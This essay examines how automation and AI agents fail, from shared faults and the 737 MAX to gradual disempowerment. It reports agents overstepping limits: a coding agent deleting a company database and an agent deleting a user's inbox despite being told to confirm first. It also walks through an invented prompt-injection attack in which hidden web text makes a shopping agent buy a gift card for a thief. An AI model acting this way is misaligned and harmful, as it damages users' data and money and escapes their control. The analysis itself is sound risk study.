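Automation tends to replace familiar human mistakes with fewer mistakes of other kinds, and an average error rate can hide the difference. A booking agent might make fewer bad choices than its users would, but book the wrong train for all of them on the same morning. An approval screen may not catch this, because it protects users only from the kinds of mistake its designer expected.

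Much of the new danger from automation arises in five ways. A fault can repeat across every case, the system can act too fast for anyone to stop it, attackers can exploit it, it can rely on a data source that a person would have questioned, and people can lose the skill they need to take over. Most of these problems can also occur in milder form when people work by hand, so the difference is often one of scale.

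### A thousand decisions a day

Suppose an office decides 1,000 benefit claims a day, and its clerks get 2% of them wrong, with each clerk's mistakes independent of the others'. The office then makes about 20 mistakes a day, and would make more than 40 by chance on only about one day in 50,000.

The office replaces the clerks with a system that makes 2 mistakes on a normal day. But on one day in 125, all 1,000 decisions are wrong because of a shared fault, a single defect that makes many automated decisions fail together. For example, an overnight update might shift a column, so that everyone gets the decision meant for the next person on the list.

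| | Clerks | System |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes on a typical day | 20 | 2 |
| Mistakes over 125 days | 2,500 | 1,248 |
| Average per day | 20 | About 10 |
| Worst day | Rarely above 40 | 1,000 |

A claimant who can't tell when the bad day will come should prefer the system, since it cuts the chance of a wrong decision from 2% to 1%. The clustering matters more to anyone who has to deal with the mistakes all at once. A food bank that can feed 40 extra families could cope with almost any day under the clerks, but not with the system's worst day.

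The average also depends on how soon somebody notices the fault. If each fault lasted three days instead of one, the system would average about 26 mistakes a day, more than the clerks. If staff caught each fault after the first hour of an eight-hour day, only about 125 claims would go wrong, and the average would fall to 3.

A fault in an automated system is harder to spot when it makes only some results wrong. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a model that hospitals were already using to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when it scored 0.63 in an independent test, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Routine use had not revealed the problem. The model could affect patients at every hospital that used it, while a doctor with equally poor judgement would have affected only their own patients.

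Clerks don't always make mistakes independently, because they share a manual and a manager, and a misprint in the manual could mislead the whole office. But any one of 20 clerks might still find the result odd and ask about it. An office that runs 20 copies of one program doesn't get a second opinion from the extra copies.

Repairs can be shared too. In early May 2026, Waymo recalled about 3,800 driverless taxis because a software defect had led some of them to drive onto flooded roads, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026). Correcting one program can fix every car, whereas a motorist who learns from experience to avoid floods does little to improve anyone else's driving.

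### Faster than anyone can step in

An AI agent can do serious damage before its user has read the first line of its log, much faster than the faulty update in the benefits office, which did its damage over a working day. ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), a set of cautionary tales from a British accountancy body, describes how a coding agent deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, in nine seconds. The founder was monitoring the agent at the time but could do nothing about it.

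Intervention works only if a person can notice the problem, understand it and act before the damage is complete. If that takes 30 seconds, someone wrongly deleting 1,000 customer records by hand, at five seconds each, would have deleted six by the time a colleague stepped in. The PocketOS agent would have finished in nine seconds. The slowness of manual work is therefore an unintended safeguard, which automation removes unless someone deliberately adds a delay.

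An agent told to wait for approval may still act without it. In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to confirm before acting, but it started deleting her inbox anyway, and she had to switch off her computer to stop it. According to ICAEW, she had tested the agent on a dummy inbox, but her real one was so large that the agent lost the original instruction. A safeguard built into the mail service, such as keeping deleted messages for 30 days, would still have worked because it does not depend on the agent's instructions.

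The most extreme version of this problem is a failure that unfolds within seconds, as can happen in a nuclear reactor. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) concluded that only a reliable automatic response will do in such cases. If nobody can provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant. Few uses of AI agents call for anything so drastic. A company can, for example, keep a copy of its database where the agent can't reach it.

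Speed is also often the reason to automate, as with automatic emergency braking, where an unnecessary stop usually does much less harm than a crash. The danger is greatest when an action is both fast and hard to undo.

### Instructions hidden in a web page

If an AI agent can read web pages and spend money, strangers may be able to get that money through prompt injection. Prompt injection is text planted where an agent will read it, which the agent then follows as if its user had written it. It can work because a language model receives both its user's request and the contents of a web page as text, and may fail to tell instructions from information.

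Palo Alto Networks' *The Invisible Death of Customer Loyalty*, from a company that sells protection against such attacks, describes how a thief might use this against shoppers. It is an invented scenario and not a report of a real theft:

1. A shopper asks an agent to buy something and to look for a discount.
2. The agent visits a coupon site that the thief has set up, which contains text that human visitors cannot see.
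3. Following that text, the agent adds a gift card to the order, with the thief as recipient.
4. The approval screen shows only the total price, and the shopper approves it.
5. The shop sends the gift card to the thief, and the shopper may not notice until the bank statement arrives.

The shopper authorised the payment but never chose the gift card. To lose the money this way by hand, the shopper would have had to add the gift card to the basket, type in a stranger's email address and pay. The thief would have had to talk the shopper into doing that, or steal the payment card details. Many thieves manage one or the other, so shopping by hand also carries risk. But invisible text has no effect on a human reader, and a telephone swindler can work on only one victim at a time. One planted page could catch every vulnerable agent that visits it, so a successful injection can act like a fault shared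 by all those agents.

The scenario depends on a badly designed approval screen. A screen that listed every item and recipient would give the shopper a fair chance of spotting the gift card, and a spending limit just above the expected price would probably block the purchase. But an itemised screen would not help a shopper who has told the agent to buy without asking.

Nobody has settled who should bear the loss when an AI agent makes a purchase the user did not intend. Kahn (2026), in *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them*, reports a June panel discussion where Courtney Robinson, of the finance platform Akoya, said that companies were negotiating liability one by one, with no common standard for such purchases. Ben Leventhal, who runs a restaurant rewards company, expected merchants to carry the risk of fraud for now, as they already do for most online sales. If he is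 right, shoppers may well get their money back, but they would first have to notice that it was missing.

### The Boeing 737 MAX and its single sensor

A system can also act on false information without any attacker. The best-documented example is the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner model, two of which crashed within five months, killing 346 people. The software responsible was conventional automation that followed a fixed rule, not AI.

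Boeing had given the plane larger engines, which tended to push its nose up in some conditions, and added software called MCAS to push it back down. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a 2019 report from the US accident investigator, explains the rule. MCAS became active when three things were true:

- The pilots were flying without the autopilot.
- The wing flaps were fully retracted.
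- The angle of attack, which is the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, appeared to be above a threshold.

MCAS tilted the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to lower the nose. The plane had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS relied on only one.

Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS lowered the nose again five seconds later if the sensor still showed a steep angle. To override it for longer, they had to cut power to the stabiliser's motor with a separate pair of switches.

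On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with its left sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than its right one. The captain's speed and altitude readings also disagreed with those of the first officer, who asked air traffic control to confirm the plane's altitude and later its speed. The crew was checking doubtful readings against another source, which MCAS did not do.

When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS lowered the nose for ten seconds. They raised it, and MCAS lowered it again. The commands stopped when the crew extended the flaps, then resumed almost two minutes later when the crew retracted them. MCAS lowered the nose more than 20 times over the next six minutes. The crew countered each movement but did not fully reverse the last few, and the plane crashed into the sea. All 189 people on board died.

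On 10 March 2019, the left sensor's reading on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to 59 degrees above the right sensor's. The crew discussed the cut-out switches and apparently used them, but by then the stabiliser was so far out of position that they had to keep pulling on the controls to stay level. The flight data suggest that power to the stabiliser was back on about half a minute before the crash. MCAS lowered the nose again, and all 157 people on board died.

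The Lion Air plane had the same fault on its previous flight but landed safely. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, recognised what was happening and told the others to use the cut-out switches, according to the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff. The captain did not mention the switches in the maintenance log, so the next crew lacked a clue that might have saved them. The committee also found that pilots had been largely unaware that MCAS existed.

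Boeing's safety assessment relied on pilots to recognise and correct an unwanted stabiliser movement quickly, within three seconds according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, on the Indonesian investigation. Boeing tested pilots' responses by moving the stabiliser in a simulator, but did not simulate the false sensor reading that might set off such a movement. Its test pilots therefore faced none of the other effects of a bad sensor, such as a shaking control column and warnings about speed and altitude. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not properly considered how several alerts at once would affect a crew.

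People also struggle with bad data. In 2009, Air France flight 447 crashed after blocked speed probes set off a series of failure messages, which French investigators found did not let the crew diagnose the problem quickly. But it is hard to imagine a pilot pushing the nose down 20 times because of one instrument while its twin showed nothing wrong. Software that compared the two sensors and did nothing when they disagreed so widely would also have ignored the false readings. The crashes are therefore a strong argument against this design but a much weaker one against automating flight controls.

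The traveller's AI agent could make a less serious mistake of the same kind. If an airline's data feed wrongly listed a flight as cancelled, the agent might buy another ticket while the traveller watched passengers board the original plane.

### Skills that fade when a machine does the work

Many automated systems rely on a person to take over when something goes wrong, as Boeing did. In a paper mainly about industrial plants, Bainbridge explains why automation makes that person worse at the job. Physical skills deteriorate without practice, so an expert operator may become a beginner again after a long time watching a machine. Beginners overcorrect and set the process swinging. They then can't tell whether the swings come from the original fault or from their own corrections.

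People usually have to take over from automation because the process is behaving strangely, which takes more skill than routine operation. They also need to know what has been happening. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone responding to a sudden alarm hasn't had that preparation.

Watching the machine closely is not a realistic solution, because even highly motivated people can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. People also tend to trust the machine's output too readily, which is known as automation bias. The machine may also compensate for a developing fault, so that nobody notices the fault until it can no longer be controlled.

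Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on skills their operators had learned by running the process by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. Her "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get so little practice. She suggested that operators run the process by hand for a short time each shift or train on a simulator, although a simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. At one plant she knew of, operators were already switching the process to manual at night when the managers were away.

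Recent medical evidence on skill loss is mixed. It comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and AI can mark suspicious growths on the screen. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyn et al., 2025) compared procedures done without AI before and after doctors began using it routinely in others. According to Sánchez, the share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as a change in the patients.

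A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table gives the share of procedures in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
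|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first phase and the last in either group. They also cite Okumura and colleagues, whose three-year study found that detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced.

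However, the trial does not rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28.3% to roughly 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the 2025 study. AI did not improve their results, so they may have paid little attention to it and never come to rely on it. Some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 procedures in the last phase.

The two studies also measured different things. Budzyn and colleagues tested doctors without AI during a period when they were using it for other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that skill might dip during use and return afterwards. That would be reassuring for a hospital that planned to give up AI, but much less so for one whose system failed unexpectedly, because its doctors would have to work without AI before their skill returned.

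### Fatigue, bias and inattention

Any of these mechanisms can make automation look reckless when compared with a person who never errs. Sánchez cites estimates that diagnostic errors affect about 12 million adult outpatients in the United States each year, and that about 795,000 Americans a year die or are permanently disabled because of them. That is nearly 2,200 people a day, more than six times the number who died in the two 737 MAX crashes combined. These cases occur one at a time in thousands of clinics, so they rarely prompt an inquiry like the one into Boeing.

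Some of this harm occurs because people become less vigilant when they are tired, busy or interrupted. Software does not get tired. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, doctors who read breast scans with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with the standard two readers. They correctly cleared the same share of healthy women, and the reading workload fell by 44%. Doctors still took part in those decisions, so the trial is more direct evidence for using AI to assist people than for replacing them.

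Other harm comes from gaps in knowledge and mistakes in reasoning, such as settling on a diagnosis too early. Sánchez also reports a randomised trial in which physicians without AI scored 74% on written diagnostic cases, while GPT-4 alone, an old model by 2026 standards, scored 92%. Anyone who insists on an unaided doctor because machines can fail must therefore also count the patients the doctor would misdiagnose.

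Prejudice can act like a fault that people share. If most of the clerks in the benefits office were a little harsher on claimants with foreign names, the same group would suffer every day, but the daily total would stay near 20, so no unusually bad day would reveal the problem. An auditor who suspected this bias in a program could rerun the same claims with only the names changed. Clerks are harder to test this way because they may remember the first version or guess the purpose of the second.

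People can also be too slow. A delay would have saved PocketOS's database, but in most other cases delay is a drawback. A claimant who waits six weeks for a correct decision may have missed the rent by then, and a count of errors would not include that harm.

### Waymo's safety record and its freeway pause

A fair comparison between automated and manual work must consider the average loss, the worst case, who bears the loss, and whether people can still do the job by hand if the system fails. Waymo's driverless taxis show why even a very good average is not enough.

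Waymo says its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles to June 2026, including 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death and 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Fortune).

These are the company's own figures, but a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found much the same. The study compared about 50 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*. The comparison needed care because Waymo had to report even trivial incidents, while human drivers never report about half of their crashes to the police. The rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 76% lower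 than for human drivers in Phoenix but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

Most serious crashes involving Waymos seem to begin with another road user. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and in 72 of them another road user ran into the Waymo. The cars' own mistakes were mostly due to excessive caution, which can still be dangerous. In October 2025, a routing error sent a car that was not cleared for freeways onto one near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in a traffic lane. An SUV trying to get round it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Most human drivers who joined a freeway by mistake would have continued to the next exit.

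The worst case is harder to judge from experience. Someone who watched the benefits system for 100 days would have a 45% chance of never seeing a bad day, and would then estimate 2 errors a day instead of 10. A long run of safe miles is likewise poor evidence about a fault that has yet to appear. Waymo also keeps changing its software and vehicles, and Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that many of those miles may have been driven with different technology from what is now on the road.

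On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into the same closed freeway construction zone near San Francisco, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company stopped offering freeway rides nationwide. It had also suspended them in May after similar incidents. The regulator said that cars had continued to enter construction zones despite the changes Waymo made then.

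Nobody was hurt in the November incidents, but Waymo then recalled what appears to be its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. Waymo listed 11 incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, and had no final fix except to keep the cars off freeways. A second recall on the same day followed a crash in May. A Waymo had stopped at a police officer's signal, but when passing traffic hid the officer, it drove on and hit another vehicle, whereas a human driver would probably have remembered the officer was there.

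Average safety figures also do not show who is at risk. Passengers choose to ride in a Waymo and can weigh its record. Pedestrians gain from its safer driving without making that choice, but road workers inside closures had no choice either and faced danger. California's regulator based its decision on that danger, calling the freeway service an "imminent hazard" because cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

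If passengers switched to human drivers, the freeway ban could still cause more injuries than it prevents. Nobody can tell from the 82% figure, because it combines freeways with city streets, and Waymo has carried paying passengers on Californian freeways only since November 2025. But the ban applies only to freeways, and Waymo still provides more than half a million rides a week on city streets, so most of the average benefit remains while the company works on the fault.

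The pause also caused little disruption because a manual fallback existed. Passengers could take a slower route or find a human driver, and Waymo could keep testing on freeways outside California with specialists behind the wheel. A single office can lose that fallback quickly, though whether a whole society could is a larger question. Suppose the benefits office needed 20 clerks, each deciding 50 claims a day, and kept only two after automating. Those two would need ten working days to redo the claims from one bad day, even if they worked as fast as before and no new claims arrived.

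## Whether many small handovers add up to a loss that cannot be undone

A benefits office that has kept only two of its clerks can borrow staff from another office when its software fails, or hire people who have done the job elsewhere. It could do neither if every office in the country had automated in the same few years. Each office might have made a sensible choice and halved its own mistakes, but together they would have lost the experienced clerks that each was relying on as a backup.

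Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues apply this worry to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that people could lose their influence over economies, governments and culture through a long series of handovers, even if no AI system tried to seize power.

### From competition to the loss of leverage

Suppose two insurers price their policies with equally good AI systems, but one has a manager approve each price change. Her approval takes a day, while the rival changes its prices within a minute and wins the best customers. The slower insurer will probably drop the approval or shrink, even if nobody at either company wants less human control. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same pressure throughout the economy and government. Sharma and colleagues add that human-AI teams could outcompete people working alone even if the teams' output drifted away from human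 values.

As organisations delegate more to AI, they need people less. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways in which people keep institutions working roughly in their interest. One is deliberate action, such as voting or choosing what to buy. The other is institutions' dependence on people, which is easy to overlook because it has always existed. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers, so neither can neglect those people completely. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to do what its citizens wanted.

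People would then find it harder to object. A strike works only if the employer needs the strikers, and an official's refusal to follow an improper order has less effect if software can carry it out. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, adds that even dictators have had to keep people alive and productive, and to worry about rebellion. Losses in one area can also cause losses in another. A company that grows rich by replacing its staff can spend the money lobbying against rules that would have protected those workers.

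Kulveit and colleagues fear that the resulting loss would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a demanding test for permanence, requiring that people have lost their influence and have no realistic way of ever restoring it.

### When the humans on a committee can be outvoted

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) try to make the loss measurable. Their model, published by the research organisation RAND, uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. Its main idea is the decisive coalition, a group that can settle a matter if its members agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it being decisive.

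Suppose a city committee of five awards housing grants by majority vote. Any three members can decide a grant, so there are ten minimal coalitions, or groups just large enough to decide. The city then replaces the members one at a time with AI systems that have a vote.

| AI members | Coalitions with only humans | Mixed coalitions | Coalitions with only AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
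| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With two AI members, the three humans can approve or block any grant if they vote together. With three AI members, the AI members can approve a grant that both humans oppose, and the humans cannot approve one without an AI member's vote.

Each replacement lowers the average number of humans in a minimal coalition by 0.6, from 3 to 2.4 to 1.8 and so on, so an auditor who tracked only that average would see nothing special about the third. The two people who remain still have their seats and votes, but they lost their power to block when somebody else left.

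The threshold depends on the voting rule. If a grant needed four votes, it would take four AI members, rather than three, to approve one without a human. But the humans would lose the ability to approve grants by themselves at the second replacement instead of the third. Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes matters such as democratic government, military force and critical infrastructure. Such a requirement can let people block decisions while leaving them unable to approve anything without AI votes.

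The three AI members also have to agree with one another before they can bypass anyone. If each were as likely to vote yes as no, independently of the others, then when both humans opposed a grant, all three would back it one time in eight. Three copies of the same model that always voted alike would all back it half the time. Requiring three AI votes is therefore a much weaker safeguard when one system fills all three seats, because the votes can go wrong together, as many automated decisions do when they share a fault.

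Moon and Boudreaux describe three pathways by which people lose their say:

- Human disenfranchisement leaves fewer people in decision-making roles.
- AI enfranchisement gives AI systems a say of their own.
- Agenda control lets AI systems shape which options reach the people who decide.

Replacing a committee member with a voting AI combines the first two. Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics for tracking such changes: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. On the grants committee, the minimal size stays at three throughout, so anyone who tracked only size would miss the change.

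Their end state is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. Three AI members that always voted together would meet this definition, because they would settle everything as a bloc, and so would a human dictator. Five AI members that often disagreed would not, even though no human would have any say. The definition therefore covers only how concentrated power is, and an auditor would still need to check whether any people hold it.

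### Choosing the options instead of casting the votes

Control of the agenda can matter even when people hold every vote. Suppose five councillors must decide what to build on the site of an old school. Two rank a park first, then housing, then a clinic. Two rank housing first, then the clinic, then the park. The fifth ranks the clinic first, then the park, then housing.

In head-to-head votes, the park beats housing by 3 to 2, housing beats the clinic by 4 to 1, and the clinic beats the park by 3 to 2. If the council votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins. An AI system that only set the order of voting could therefore produce any of the three results, even with every councillor voting honestly and all ten minimal coalitions still consisting entirely of humans.

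Leaving an option out is simpler still. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this agenda control and considers it the subtlest of the three pathways, because people never learn about the options that the AI excluded. The travel agent that listed three flights and no train did this on a small scale. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* finds it in military software that recommends actions to commanders. IAPS argues that this software structures the decision before the commander enters it, and that commanders short of time can't easily verify its recommendations. The software has attracted little scrutiny because people assume that advice preserves human judgement.

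Councillors could protect themselves by taking turns to set the order and by letting any member add an option. Both depend on somebody knowing the site well enough to think of what is missing.

### Which steps have evidence

Organisations are delegating more to AI. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes the US military rapidly building AI into its work, from routine analysis to more autonomous systems. *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that an MIT study of more than 20 companies found employees moving into supervisory roles. This may be an early sign of the future described in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (CBS News), in which people become thoughtless "approvers". But a supervisor who directs ten agents could also have more influence than she had when she did one person's work.

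There is some support for the idea that speed pushes people out of decisions. *AI as Strategist* (2026) draws on experiments in which AI acted as strategist, and these point to a world where agents trade dozens of moves a day. It warns that human decision-makers could become "helpless observers". However, governments may be slower to give up decisions about war than these experiments suggest.

Boudreaux recommends watching trends in how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks a single system handles. Most of the available figures, such as those for the Polish job centres and Cigna's doctors, are snapshots that don't show whether control was growing or shrinking. Anthropic's comparison of new and experienced users of its coding agent is more suggestive of a trend, because the experienced users let it act unasked more often.

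The later steps are mostly forecasts. Nobody has shown that AI made a government or company neglect people because it no longer needed them. The nearest comparison is probably with governments that live on oil revenue. They depend less on their citizens' work, and many are authoritarian, but Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Institutions that lose one reason to serve people may still serve them if other reasons are well established. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes institutions treating human judgement as an expensive bottleneck, but it sets its account around 2049, so it explains how the process might work without showing that it has begun.

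Even the definition of gradual disempowerment is unsettled. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that would define it clearly, and says this is needed even for military systems alone. Moon and Boudreaux's model is a start, but a government has no single voting rule that could be used to count coalitions, and somebody would have to judge who actually has the power to decide what.

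### Whether people could take the decisions back

An obvious objection is that people can revoke what they delegate. Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI, argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of notes he calls very rough, he writes that people will understand the problem much better once it starts and could use powerful AI to help solve it. If everyone were losing power, he adds, they would all have a strong reason to stop it.

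Boudreaux gives three reasons why trying to take power back from AI might fail. AI systems in control would have to agree to hand it back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from every institution at once would be costly and complicated. The first reason applies only if people have already lost control, so it can't explain how they would lose it. The second and third could apply much earlier.

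The evidence on lost skills is mixed, at least in medicine, but a country that keeps a larger reserve of skilled staff can rebuild its workforce faster. Suppose that a country needs 20,000 benefits clerks, that training takes two years, and that each experienced clerk can train four others at a time. If the country has kept 1,000 clerks, it will have 25,000 after four years. If it has kept 100, it will have only 12,500 after six years and will need eight to pass 20,000. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations measure this capacity to reverse course before they need it.

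Taking back a delegated decision is also harder for one organisation alone than for all of them together. The insurer that brings back its manager's approval loses customers again unless its rival does the same. Mowshowitz doubts that countries and companies will coordinate well enough, and warns that people may take irreversible steps before anyone finds a solution. Releasing a very capable model for anyone to download would be one such step, because nobody can recall the copies.

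How much this matters depends on whether staying in charge sets a company back once or every year. Suppose two companies start out equal. If one loses 10% of its size once, while it makes sure its AI is trustworthy, it can stay at 90% of its rival's size indefinitely. If human control reduces its relative size by 5% every year, it will fall below half its rival's size in 14 years and to about 8% in 50. Davidson sees no need for a permanent handicap, because an owner could let aligned AI run the business without supervision and still keep the profits. Mowshowitz thinks owners who do this will soon stop being in charge. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, they would keep formal authority but lose real authority.

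The British monarchy shows how much formal authority can differ from actual control. The country's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king doesn't set tax rates or decide how the money is spent. The monarchy is a poor example of an unnoticed loss, though, because kings fought to keep their powers and Charles I was executed in the struggle.

### Resistance and earlier machines

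Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts like that of Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens the danger but leave out feedback that would slow it, because they treat people as onlookers. Workers have resisted automation before. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now under threat are highly skilled and may be better at organising than the machine-breakers were.

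He also doubts that the loss would be global. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States does, and China's government tightly controls how AI is deployed. Countries that automate at different speeds could learn from one another's mistakes. But competition could cancel some of that benefit if the cautious countries felt they were falling behind.

Societies have absorbed a great deal of automation without losing control of their governments. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* accepts that democracies have survived earlier technologies, but argues that AI could change the balance of power between citizens and their rulers because it may eventually remove most of the need for human work. Power looms put weavers out of work, but mill owners still needed people to run the looms. Hollywood's writers had leverage because the studios needed scripts. If that need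 disappears, the survival of democracies through earlier automation is weak evidence that they will survive AI.

Jedlička's argument therefore counts more against a smooth, unnoticed decline than against the loss of control itself. He acknowledges that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived. He also thinks some of the most serious disruption may come from how people react to the prospect of advanced AI, not only from the technology.

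The economist Tyler Cowen asks in *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) when humans were ever in control. He expects many people to own AI systems and these systems to check one another, and sees little reason to think they would collude against humans. Mowshowitz replies that people could lose control without any collusion. Nobody planned the modern economy either, but it served people tolerably well because they did the work and made the decisions. Even AI systems that competed fiercely could leave people with little bargaining power.

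### AI that gives people more say

Delegation might also increase people's influence. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* suggests that AI could help citizens deal with long lists of ballot questions that few have time to study, and could make government more responsive to them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) imagines agents that detect manipulation and organise people against overreach by companies or governments. Davidson thinks that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, since people are often selfish and incompetent.

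These benefits depend on whose wishes the AI serves. A voter's own agent might strengthen the voter, but the Carnegie Endowment also warns that a perfectly obedient AI bureaucracy would let leaders "wear the state like an exoskeleton" and avoid human checks. This could happen even if every system did exactly what its user asked.

Davidson accepts this danger and considers it more likely than the one Kulveit and colleagues describe. He argues that people will still own companies and other assets when wages disappear, and that governments can tax whatever AI systems earn. So those with wealth or high office would keep their power while most others lost theirs. He guesses that, if AI is aligned, the disempowerment of everyone is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This is an important correction to the forecast, but ordinary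 citizens lose influence in either case. Those who live on savings or public payments also depend heavily on the state's goodwill, because they can't go back to work if the money stops.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong, under *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, argues that this kind of problem has a technical solution in corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it. Corrigible systems would remove Boudreaux's worry that AI might refuse to give power back, but they would not retrain the clerks or give the insurer a reason to slow down if its rival did not.

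### A loss that no single decision caused

People who think that losing a choice is bad in itself have to say whose choice it was. Each insurer and benefits office chose freely, and a citizen with one vote among millions never decided much alone. But citizens could lose their place in a group that was able to say no, as the last two humans on the grants committee did. Pettit's idea of non-domination fits this well, because people would be subject to a power they could no longer check, even if it treated them kindly. As Noema's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* puts it, "a decision explained is still a decision imposed", so better explanations would not restore the check.

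On the comparative account, the harm is hard to assign to individual replacements. Suppose grants become worse once AI members can outvote the humans. With exactly three AI members, undoing any one replacement would restore the humans' power to block, so each replacement counts as harming the applicants. With four, the AI members could still outvote the humans after any one replacement was undone, so no single replacement counts as harmful, although the grants are just as bad. A defender of the account can compare the committee after all four replacements with one that made none. This comparison identifies the harm but doesn't determine how much of it to attribute to each replacement.

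If the AI-run committee made better grants, none of the replacements would count as a harm on this account. But good individual results can hide a later loss. Acemoglu and colleagues (2026) model a society in which AI advice improves people's decisions but weakens their incentive to learn, and so to add to shared general knowledge. If people readily cut back their effort to learn and the advice is accurate enough, that knowledge eventually vanishes, even though the personal advice remains good. Welfare in the model is highest when the advice is only moderately accurate. The result is theoretical, but it shows that someone who cares only about outcomes also has a reason to look beyond individual decisions.

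On the view that harm depends on agreement, each handover may be acceptable even though nobody agreed to their combined effect. Handovers also affect people who were not asked, and the user's agreement does not cover their losses. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) simulated an AI assistant helping one person while a bystander shared the same space. When the assistant could intervene directly and worked out what its user wanted, the bystander lost power in 96% of the settings, compared with 27% when the assistant instead tried to increase its user's power to act.

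A society could vote on all the handovers together, but a bare majority might not be enough. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) identify three reasons to withhold collective consent from an option: too few people support it, a minority needs protection from it, or a decisively better option exists. To protect minorities, they adapt a rule that lets a group block a share of the options roughly proportional to its size. Under the original rule, if there were ten ways to run the benefits system, 35% of citizens could rule out three. Claimants who dreaded an AI official might then be able to block a plan that most other people liked.

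A permanent handover of decisions to AI would bind people who are not yet born and could not have agreed to it, even if today's voters approved it. Mill thought that people could not validly sell even themselves into slavery. A law could instead let AI systems decide benefit claims for five years, and pay for enough trained clerks to take over the work if the law lapsed. The people affected at that point could then decide whether to renew it.
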